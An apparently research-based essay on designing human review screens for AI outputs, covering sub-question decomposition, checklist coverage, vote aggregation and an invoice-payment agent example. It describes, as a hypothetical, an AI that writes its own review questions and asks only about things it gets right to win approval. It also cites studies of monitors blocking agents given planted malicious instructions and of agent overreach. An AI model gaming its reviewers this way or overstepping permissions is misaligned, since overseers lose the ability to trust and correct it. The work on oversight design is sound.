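With optional questions, reviewers must turn the answers into a judgment themselves. A screen could instead split the task into smaller questions, collect the answers and let software combine them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model broke each item into an average of about nine sub-questions and answered them all. People had to answer the sub-questions on which the model's confidence was low, and could change its answers to the others. The model then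 combined all the answers into a final one.

The paper reports gains of 10, 25 and 18 percentage points on three kinds of task, but each gain was measured on very few items. The table shows how many items a majority vote of up to three people got right, with and without sub-questions, and how many GPT-5-mini got right alone. The model had low confidence on all of the items.

| Task | Items | People alone | People with sub-questions | GPT-5-mini alone |
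|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The three gains total eight items. People's answers contributed little to the largest gain, 25 points on long texts, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the sub-questions for those texts. GPT-5-mini achieved the same result alone, so the gain probably reflects the model's own work.

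The result is more encouraging for facts that can be looked up online. The model passed almost half of the sub-questions to people, who could search the web, and the combined score beat both the model alone and people alone, though it beat people by only two items. This setup is the closest to that of the contract reviewer, who would also answer a narrow question from a source.

On the other tasks, sub-questions did harm or made little difference. The science result may exaggerate the harm, because the correct answer was always listed first, which could have helped anyone who tended to pick the first option. On the deception task, people had to say whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Guessing would have got about half of the 17 right, so a score of zero suggests that the combined answers no longer addressed that question. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split the conversations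 by topic, such as gardening, and that none of its sub-questions were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

This experiment can't show whether people found errors in the parts, because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers. Someone could answer every sub-question correctly and still get the item wrong. The paper also contradicts itself about whether people saw the model's proposed answers. It describes an interface that showed them beside the sub-questions, but states in its analysis that people worked without seeing them.

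The same study tested a simpler kind of help, showing people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on items the model had got right and by 5 points on items it had got wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

### Pre-filled answers

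A larger study by an overlapping group, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tried to keep the sub-questions focused on the purpose of the review. It collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, robot plans that might be unsafe, and conversations in which an AI might be lying. In one condition, Google's Gemini stated the overall objective, split the item into sub-questions and explained why each was relevant. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident of, which raters could edit. Raters answered the remaining sub-questions and then reviewed the final answer Gemini assembled.

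The table shows how often a vote of three raters was right, depending on whether Gemini alone had answered the item correctly. The figures marked "about" are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Raters | All items | Items Gemini got right | Items Gemini got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| With sub-questions | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy rose by two points, but the gain came entirely from items that Gemini got right. Raters with sub-questions were right on roughly 290 more of those items and on roughly 210 fewer of the items Gemini got wrong. An organisation that would otherwise use Gemini's answer gains nothing when a reviewer agrees with a correct one. It pays for review to catch wrong answers, and raters with sub-questions caught far fewer of them.

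Copying some of Gemini's answers would produce a similar pattern. If raters had adopted Gemini's answer on 40% of the items and worked as before on the rest, their accuracy would have risen to about 87% where Gemini was right and fallen to about 22% where it was wrong.

The interface made copying easy. On a large set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers and left no blank boxes in 86.5% of sessions. Most raters on those questions were therefore endorsing its answers instead of supplying their own.

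Having the AI fill in only the answers it is confident about depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, though it seems a sensible way to save time. Xu and colleagues found that on the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI misreads a clause with full confidence, it will fill in the box, and the reviewer will see a blank only where the AI's confidence was low.

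Raters also seem to have become more willing to approve robot plans when they were given sub-questions. They correctly judged 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans without help but only 84.9% with sub-questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. They also sorted the items by the answers Gemini gave when working alone. On two of the datasets, Gemini could search the web for those answers, but the version that helped raters could not, so some raters saw a different answer from the one used to sort the item.

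On the questions about cultures, most of the apparent advantage of sub-questions initially came from a difference in the answer forms. Raters without help typed their answers in many different formats, and the software discarded 25.8% of them. Raters with sub-questions used a form that limited what they could type, and the software discarded less than 0.1% of their answers. The researchers then corrected the problem.

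Still, a second kind of help produced nearly the same pattern. Raters who saw three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order, were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet alone got wrong, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Both designs showed people the model's answers. But on a small set of questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

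### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people rely on an answer once they have seen it, a screen could ask for their own judgment first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping one ingredient for another. Some had to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

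People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also brought more benefit to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help. Because the main result combines three designs, it is weaker evidence for having people decide first than for interrupting them in general.

A first judgment may not help much if it is only a guess. Everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, but the freelancers still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. In the earlier experiment, people's first judgments were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little reason to defend them. A contract reviewer who types a guess before opening clause 9 would also have little reason to defend it.

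In the freelancers' experiment, an extra group of ten people formed their own judgments by researching the same 48 items without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen the answers. Similar accuracy doesn't make the two methods equally useful for finding errors, because someone who hasn't seen an answer can't copy it.

Each item had two options, so if such a person's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, the person would disagree with 73% of its 12 wrong answers (about 9) and 27% of its 36 right ones (about 10). That gives a d′ of about 1.2. The real figure would probably be lower, since some items are hard for everyone. The group was also tiny, and its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

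Someone then has to settle the 19 disagreements. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule for each combination of dataset and settings, picked after seeing the results, averaged 0.3 points below simply using whichever source was more accurate. For a contract, rereading clause 9 is a better method. Shi and colleagues recommend testing designs that ask for a judgment first, especially on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

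### Explanations phrased as questions

An AI can also phrase its feedback as a question instead of telling the reviewer its conclusion. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically sound. Some people got no feedback, some got an explanation of why the reasoning was flawed or sound, and others got the same kind of information as a question. The people who got questions recognised flawed statements better than either other group.

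This is the most favourable result for questions written by an AI, but the AI in the experiment was always correct, so its questions could point people directly to the flaw. The experiment therefore could not show whether questions protect people when the AI is wrong. GPT-4, by contrast, had to write questions about its own mistakes without knowing where they were.

Someone who writes questions for a contract review may know from experience that notice periods are easy to get wrong and expensive to miss. They can put a question about notice periods on every form without knowing where the mistakes in a particular summary are or asking the AI which of its answers need checking.

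## When do correct answers to the parts give a wrong judgment of the whole?

Suppose the summary of the supply contract also omits an automatic renewal in clause 10. A reviewer can answer the question about clause 9 correctly and the organisation can fix the notice period, but the manager can still end up committed for another year because no question covered renewal. A reviewer asked to endorse the whole summary might notice the omission. Whether reviewers catch more errors with specific questions depends on how many errors the questions cover and how many of the others reviewers still notice.

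### How much the questions have to cover

Let *k* be the share of errors that the questions cover. A reviewer who has the questions catches a share *p* of the covered errors and *u* of the uncovered ones. With an endorsement prompt, the same reviewer would catch a share *e* of all errors. Specific questions catch more when

*kp* + (1 − *k*)*u* > *e*

If *p* is larger than *u*, this means that

*k* > (*e* − *u*)/(*p* − *u*)

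Suppose a reviewer who answers specific questions catches 70% of the errors the questions cover (*p* = 0.7) and 10% of the others (*u* = 0.1), while a reviewer given the endorsement prompt catches 30% of all errors (*e* = 0.3). The specific questions then do better only if they cover more than a third of the errors. The reviewer who answers them catches 22% of all errors if they cover a fifth, and 46% if they cover three-fifths.

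The result depends heavily on *u*. If the questions didn't distract the reviewer, *u* would equal *e*, and even one good question would be an improvement. If the reviewer ignored everything outside the questions, *u* would be zero and the questions would have to cover at least 43% of errors.

*k* is easy to overestimate because it is the share of errors that the questions cover, not the share of facts. Ten questions about a summary with 20 statements can cover half of the statements but very few of the errors. This happens if the questions are about names and dates, which the AI usually gets right, and the errors are in the exceptions. Questions are especially likely to miss omissions, because the summary contains no statement to prompt a question about them.

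Adding questions raises *k* but may lower *p*. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for review. For each additional file in a request, the odds that any given file received a comment were about 8.7% lower. At that rate, the odds would be about 60% lower with ten more files. Reviewers could well spread their attention in the same way across a long form, although questions differ from files, and larger requests may differ from smaller ones in other ways.

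One experiment gives a rough value for *k*. In the software-inspection study described earlier, students found more faults with "scenarios", procedures that each targeted one kind of fault. The follow-up, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* by Porter and Votta, tested 18 professional developers in teams of three. The scenarios addressed fewer than half of the known faults, but teams using them still found 38% of the total, compared with 21% for teams that had a general checklist or no guidance.

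Only six professional teams took part. The students in the earlier study did no worse on faults outside their scenario, which suggests that *u* was close to *e*. Experiments in medicine give less reassurance that the two are close.

### Narrowed attention

Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that eye tracking showed more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness.

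*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn to look for problems other than the one that prompted the scan, so they might be better at noticing a real disease than a gorilla. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested this by asking 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of them missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. When 30 other radiologists saw the same scan with a checklist of possible findings, only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes.

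The second group's list named both findings, so in the model's terms the study compares an uncovered error (*u* = 34% for the mass) with a covered one (*p* = 97%), rather than a narrow task with a general one. It doesn't show how many radiologists would have found the mass if asked only whether the scan was normal.

The comparison is also rough because Williams and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, the second group worked online, and the results depend on one patient's scan. No one in the second group ticked the mass or the lymph nodes on a normal scan, so the list did not produce false alarms about those. But nearly half ticked pneumonia on the abnormal scan, and the paper does not list pneumonia among that patient's abnormalities.

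The 34% may be too high. It counts everyone who answered "yes" when asked afterwards whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer. Three of those 17 had answered "no" to at least one earlier question about whether they had noticed anything different or any other medically relevant finding. Some of them may just have been agreeing with the question.

Two other experiments that Hults and colleagues describe come closer to the missing comparison. In one, specialists read brain scans of 60 patients known to have lesions. A routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, which makes *e* about 65%. Radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, which makes *p* about 93%. However, different people did the two kinds of reading.

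The other experiment compares *e* with *u*. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, and the rest just watched.

| Object in the video | Noticed while just watching | Noticed while counting |
|---|---|---|
| Swab at the edge | 16 of 34 (47%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
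| Suture in the centre | 31 of 34 (91%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |

The counting task made people miss the swab but not the suture. Similarly, the radiologists in Williams and colleagues' study missed the breast mass, which was outside the chest wall, more often than the lymph nodes inside it. A reviewer asked about the notice period in clause 9 might therefore still spot another mistake in that clause but miss a wrong liability cap ten pages later.

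The loss is probably smaller in document review, because a contract reviewer can stop and reread, while counting movements in a video takes constant attention. Hults and colleagues also warn that many medical studies do not establish that inattentional blindness caused the misses. For example, once someone has noticed one strange object, a second is no longer unexpected. Reviewers who regularly find errors outside the questions may likewise learn to keep looking for them. The experiments make it plausible that *u* is below *e*, but they cannot be used to estimate the gap for contract summaries.

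### From answers to a verdict

Even when the questions cover every error, an organisation needs a rule for turning the answers into a decision. The strictest rule blocks an output if any item fails. Suppose a form has ten items and each has a 3% chance of failing by mistake when the summary is sound. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one item fails is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A reviewer who is 97% accurate on each item would block about 236 of 900 sound summaries. The number would be lower if mistakes clustered, for example if one badly scanned contract caused several.

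A more lenient rule reduces false rejections but can let most errors through. The table compares three rules for summaries with exactly one error. One of the items covers that error, and the reviewer catches it 70% of the time.

| Rule for blocking a summary | Sound summaries blocked | Faulty summaries blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any item fails | 26% | 77% |
| At least two items fail | 3% | 18% |
| A second reviewer confirms a failed item | 1% | 49% |

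Under the first rule, 7 of the 77 percentage points come from false alarms on other items. In those cases the summary is blocked, but nobody has found the real error. The second rule makes sense when one fault usually produces several failed items, as a disease produces several symptoms. It is a bad rule for a contract, where a single wrong notice period is enough to cause the loss. An average score has the same weakness, since a summary that passes nine items out of ten gets 90%.

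The last row assumes that the second reviewer also misses 30% of errors, independently of the first. That is probably too pessimistic, because the second reviewer knows exactly which clause to read.

Reviewers could instead combine the parts in their heads and give one overall rating. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, refused to switch from this method to itemised ratings of grant proposals. The agency objected because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material, according to *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006).

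The agency had a point, because the better method seems to vary with what people are judging. In *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales*, 303 students used both 17 overall items and 160 narrower ones, sometimes while keeping an eight-digit number in mind. The overall ratings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.74 between ratings made with and without the number. The physicians who rated medical answers sentence by sentence agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. Splitting the judgment seems to suit facts that a person can check one at a time, such as most of those in a contract summary.

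Many review forms ask about specific items and then ask for an overall verdict, so the verdict is not an independent check. Consumer research has found that asking people to rate a product's separate qualities can raise or lower their overall rating. Similarly, a reviewer who has just passed ten items may feel that the whole output should be approved.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Combining answers gets harder when several people review the same output. Suppose an organisation accepts a summary only if it is entirely accurate and leaves out nothing important, and three reviewers disagree about one summary.

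| | Accurate? | Complete? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each reviewer's are consistent, as they are here. Software that takes a majority vote on each requirement will accept the summary, but the reviewers will reject it two to one if they vote on the summary itself. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox.

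*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses a theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 about procedures that turn individual judgments on connected questions into group judgments. No such procedure can always give consistent results if it works for any consistent set of opinions people might hold, counts everyone equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. The simplest solution is to treat the questions differently. The organisation can let people vote on the requirements and derive the verdict from the results, or let them vote only on the verdict. It has to choose in advance, because otherwise whoever counts the votes can pick the result.

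In *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compared whether voting on the parts or voting on the conclusion is more likely to reach the truth. They built on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one alone. Voting on the parts is always better for reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake along the way. If only the verdict matters, voting on the parts is usually still better, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable, as their earlier chapter *Democracy and Argument* (2004) also reports.

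An example shows how those cases arise. Suppose a summary must meet two requirements, and three reviewers each judge each requirement correctly 80% of the time, independently. A majority is then right about a single requirement 89.6% of the time. If the summary is sound, voting on the requirements accepts it about 80% of the time (0.896²). If the reviewers vote on the whole summary instead, each accepts a sound one only 64% of the time (0.8²), and a majority accepts it about 70% of the time.

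| | Vote on each requirement | Vote on the whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sound summaries accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Summaries that fail one requirement rejected | 91% | 93% |

When reviewers vote on the whole summary, a doubt about either requirement becomes a vote against it. Voting on the whole therefore catches slightly more faulty summaries than voting on the parts, but it also rejects many more sound ones, so most of the difference comes from a lower threshold for objecting. If 900 of 1,000 summaries are sound and the other 100 fail one requirement, voting on the whole catches between two and three more faulty summaries and rejects 88 more sound ones. It would be the better choice only if missing a faulty summary were more than 36 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. Voting on the parts also shows whoever corrects the summary what to fix.

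These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three copy "30 days" from the summary, both methods will accept it.

Courts face the same choice. An American civil jury often gives a general verdict, which states only who wins. The judge can instead ask for a special verdict, in which the jurors answer written questions, such as whether a driver was negligent and whether the negligence caused the injury. The judge then works out from the answers who wins.

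In California, nine of twelve jurors can answer a question in a civil case, and under the standard instructions the same nine do not have to agree on each answer. If nine jurors find that a driver was negligent and a different nine find that the negligence caused the injury, as few as six may believe both. The driver then loses even though only half of the jury thinks the driver should. Wisconsin avoids this by requiring the same five-sixths of the jurors to agree on every question a claim depends on.

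Federal courts can also ask a jury for both a general verdict and written answers to specific questions. If the answers are consistent with one another but conflict with the verdict, the judge can follow the answers, send the jury back to reconsider or order a new trial. A review system could likewise treat a conflict between the answers to specific questions and the overall verdict as a reason for another look. However, courts have these rules for legal reasons, and the rules don't show which kind of verdict is more often correct.

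### Who chooses the questions

The value of *k* depends on who writes the questions, although the coverage model treats it as fixed. An AI that has misread clause 9 may well not ask about it. The freelancers had this problem with GPT-4's questions.

Suppose an AI writes questions about 60% of the statements in its own summaries, but those statements contain only 20% of its errors. The form would look much more thorough than a plain endorsement prompt, but with the earlier values of *p*, *u* and *e*, reviewers would catch 22% of the errors instead of 30%.

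Reviewers tend to focus on what an AI's review mentions. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review and sometimes without help. The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Those who started from its reviews reported a larger number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

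Developers working alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those with an AI review mostly commented on the same parts. An organisation pays for a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed, but two reviewers who follow the same list are more likely to miss the same things.

A different AI may still miss problems that people would notice. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) asked ChatGPT to review 179 pull requests for which people had already suggested improvements. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points the people had made. But about 40% of the extra issues it found were meaningful, so its list would have been useful alongside theirs but a poor replacement for it. Newer models may overlap more with human reviewers.

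Training could make the problem worse. If an AI is rewarded when reviewers pass its outputs, and it also writes the questions, it can increase its reward by asking about things it usually gets right. A training process that favours whatever gets approval can produce this behaviour even if the AI has no intention to deceive.

Having people write the questions avoids that conflict of interest, but their questions can also come to cover a smaller share of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and a form covers 50 of them, so *k* is 50%. The developer uses the reviewers' answers to improve the AI and eliminates 40 of the covered errors. The form covers only 10 of the 60 errors that remain, so *k* has fallen to 17%, below the one-third needed in the earlier example. The AI now makes fewer errors, but the form catches fewer of the remaining ones than an endorsement prompt would.

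### Adding "What else is wrong?"

An obvious response is to end the form with an open question, such as "What else is wrong with this summary?" In the coverage model, this should raise *u*. If it brought *u* back up to *e*, specific questions would work better than asking for approval whenever *p* was larger than *e*, however few errors the questions covered.

Hults and colleagues describe an experiment with abdominal scans that offers some support. The researchers told radiologists that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors, which gave them a reason to concentrate on one organ, but also asked them to report anything concerning. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, yet found about as many abnormalities in the other one. The open request may have kept them looking. But they found only 44% of the abnormalities overall, there was no comparison group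 without the open request, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

Asking afterwards seems to do much less. In another experiment in the same review, 32 surgeons and trainees guided a camera through a model head containing a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only four said yes. After more specific questions, 13 counted as having noticed at least one of the two. Some of the extra nine may have been agreeing with a leading question, but others had probably seen the screw or the nerve and not thought it worth reporting. Unlike a reviewer who still has the contract open, the participants couldn't go back and look.

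Developers already ask AI reviewers this kind of question. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, includes a second pass headed "What Bugs Did You Miss?", in which the AI must re-examine the code for problems it overlooked, including those caused by interactions between several changed lines. A model will do this second reading whenever asked, but a person who has just answered ten questions may feel that the work is done.

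None of these experiments compared a list of specific questions with the same list plus a final open question, so the effect of adding one is still a guess. There is reason to doubt it would help, because a general reminder to ask whether the order made sense did not lead the chemotherapy nurses to catch any of the planted errors. Putting the open question first might work better, because the reviewer would read the summary before the specific questions drew attention to particular clauses.

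Either way, most summaries will have nothing else wrong with them, so "nothing" will usually be the right answer. A reviewer who hasn't checked will also enter "nothing", so that answer is as hard to interpret as "approve".

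## How should a review screen for AI outputs be built and tested?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and propose payments. A supplier invoices the company for 120 toner cartridges at €75 each, and the agent proposes to pay €9,000 to the bank account printed on the invoice. But the warehouse's signed delivery note shows only 100 cartridges, and the account isn't the one in the company's supplier record. If the review screen shows only the question "Pay €9,000 to this supplier?", the reviewer can't see either problem there.

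The table lists six design choices for a better screen. "Tested" means researchers have tried the choice on people reviewing AI outputs, though not on invoices. "Inferred" means it relies mainly on evidence from other fields, and "untested" means it rests on reasoning alone.

| Choice | Status | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Send only some payments to a person | Partly tested | Experiments with AI agents and permission prompts |
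| Write a question for each known or likely fault | Inferred | Hospital checklists and software inspection |
| Have reviewers answer from the source before they see the agent's figure | Mostly inferred | Data entry and device pairing |
| Show evidence without a verdict | Tested, with mixed results | Experiments on fact-checking and approval screens |
| Add an open question and a "cannot tell" option | Untested | Reasoning about what the other questions miss |
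| Decide in advance which answers block a payment | Untested | Calculation |

### Which payments need a person

Software should first make every comparison it can make reliably. The company holds both account numbers in digital form, so nobody should have to compare them by eye. The delivery note is a scan with handwriting, which a person may read better than software can. The company might let the agent pay without review when the account and price match its records, the invoice number is new and the total is under €500. Every other invoice would go to a reviewer.

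Hossain and colleagues tested an automated monitor that kept its own record of what an agent had done and could block the agent's next action. In 120 runs with planted malicious instructions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 without the monitor and 6 with it. For a second agent, the figures were 58 and 7. With the monitor, each agent also completed 4 fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks in a matching set. But when the monitor had incomplete records and blocked any action it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

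Some actions may be too dangerous for anyone to approve with a click. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated check is designed to always block an agent from sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to turn the check off or run the command themselves. A company could similarly require anyone changing a supplier's bank details to do it outside the payment screen.

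The company should test its rules before relying on them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by an agent than people who were asked about its actions as they came up. (This compares the first 94 eligible participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points.) The people who were asked still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Unlike these participants, a finance department can run draft rules on last year's payments and count how many known mistakes would have gone through.

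Review can also fail when everything is sent to a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 user reports partly to weak user review of an agent's actions. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command without its effect on the user's files.

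### Writing and revising the questions

The company can start with payments it has had to correct, complaints from suppliers and findings by auditors, then add frauds committed against similar firms. Someone who processes invoices should write the questions, because an agent that has misread a document may not produce a question about the part it misread.

| Fault | Question for the reviewer | What software compares the answer with |
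|---|---|---|
| Paying for goods that never arrived | "How many cartridges does the signed delivery note show?" | Quantity on the invoice |
| Paying more than the agreed price | "What price per cartridge does the signed order give?" | Price on the invoice |
| Paying twice for one delivery | "What delivery date does the invoice give?" | Deliveries the company has already paid for |
| Paying a fraudster | "What account number did the supplier give when you phoned the number in our records?" | Account in the proposed payment |

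The reviewer needs the last question only when the account has changed. That question directs them to a source outside the invoice, because a fraudster who can put a false account number on an invoice can also add a false phone number.

First drafts of such questions are often ambiguous. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the ambiguous ones. The researchers used a checklist of 21 yes/no items about how well researchers report a type of statistical study, which experts had already applied to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress. Five language models answered the same items, giving a reason and supporting quotations for each answer, and the researchers looked for items on which the models and the experts disagreed.

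The worst item asked whether a paper included plots "for each model", meaning each statistical model its authors had tried. The language models gave the experts' answer only about 10% of the time. Guessing would have matched about 50% of the time, which suggests that the language models and the experts consistently read the item differently. The language models often said yes if they found one plot, while the experts wanted a plot for every statistical model.

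The researchers used four rules to revise the checklist. They replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, split items that asked two questions, removed "if" clauses, and limited items to information a paper could be expected to contain. For example, "If classification of cases in a trajectory is the goal, is entropy reported?" became "Is entropy reported?" The table shows the rules applied to the invoice.

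| Problem | Draft question | Revised question |
|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Is the delivery satisfactory?" | "How many cartridges does the signed delivery note show?" |
| Two questions in one | "Are the quantity and price right?" | One question about the quantity and another about the price |
| Condition | "If the delivery was short, has the total been reduced?" | "What total does the invoice give?" (software works out what is due) |
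| Answer not in the documents | "Did the supplier mean to charge for delivery?" | "What delivery charge does the invoice list?" |

After the revision, agreement among the models and the expert answers on the same papers rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 to 0.60, and it was about 0.60 on papers about two other topics. But the researchers had dropped four difficult items, including the one about plots, which could raise agreement even if the remaining items stayed the same. Ten of the 15 pairings among the six raters were between two language models. For the original papers, the researchers converted the experts' old answers to fit the new items instead of asking them again. The study therefore shows that disagreement is useful for finding bad wording, but not that people agree more with one another when they use the new wording.

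A company could have two employees and a model answer its draft questions for 40 past invoices, then read their reasons wherever the answers differ. It should test the revised questions on other invoices, since wording that fixes problems in the first 40 may not work as well elsewhere. It should be slow to drop a question just because people disagree about the answer, since handwritten delivery notes, for example, may cause most of the disagreement and most of the overpayments.

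### Answering from the source

The reviewer opens the scanned delivery note beside an empty box and types "100". The screen doesn't show the agent's payment, which covers 120, until the reviewer has entered a number. If the box had been pre-filled with "120", the reviewer could have skipped the note.

Research on data entry supports having people type the value again. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned people to different ways of checking typed data. Checking by eye left 14 times as many errors in the data as the better methods. In double entry, a person types the data a second time and software finds the differences, much as it would compare the reviewer's "100" with the agent's "120". But the participants were checking copied data, not an AI's reading of a document, so the size of the benefit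 may differ for invoices.

At least one existing review tool makes people finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes the tool, which is used to assess documents such as research papers and grant proposals. It then shows the two assessments side by side and highlights the differences. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper but did not test whether it helps reviewers find errors.

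The drawback is that reviewers redo some of the agent's work. People may do this even when nobody asks them to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

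The participants then designed screens that would discourage them from regrading. Two of the four groups left out the accept/reject decision for each test and included only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted to focus on a subset of answers, such as those of students just below the pass mark or those the AI was least confident about.

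Faas and colleagues did not measure how many grading errors people caught, so we can't tell from their workshops whether these designs would work better than regrading. Working out a mark first guards against copying the AI's, but doing it for all 82 answers was too much work. Specific questions are a compromise. The reviewer of an invoice, for example, rereads three or four facts and leaves the rest to the agent.

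A company that uses a model's confidence to choose which invoices to review should also review some chosen at random, because the model can assign high confidence to a figure it has misread. Unlike the graders, the company can't remove the decision on each item, because each payment must be either sent or withheld.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

After the reviewer answers, the screen can describe what the payment would do: "This pays for 120 cartridges and goes to an account we have never paid before." The description doesn't label the payment safe or suspicious, because people in the fact-checking experiment did worse after seeing an AI's wrong verdict but not after seeing only its quotations.

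Hossain and colleagues tested a similar kind of statement. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent tries to send a file of raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The d′ and c values in the table come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the published counts.

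| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

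People refused more of both kinds of request as the screens improved, but d′ also rose, so they seem to have got better at telling the two apart. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The effect of adding the statement is much less certain. After adjustment, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than people who saw only the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The statement made no difference to forbidden requests that depended on several linked steps, as people approved 7 of 30 on each screen.

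A wrong statement could mislead reviewers, as a wrong verdict does. Hossain and colleagues therefore linked each claim to the events behind it, and recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong statements. On the invoice screen, "120 cartridges" could link to the relevant line of the invoice. If the software can't find a delivery note, it should display "no delivery note found" instead of leaving a blank.

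The screen also has to show the exact payment that will go out. If the agent changes the amount or account after the review, the software should cancel the approval and ask again.

### Catching what the questions miss

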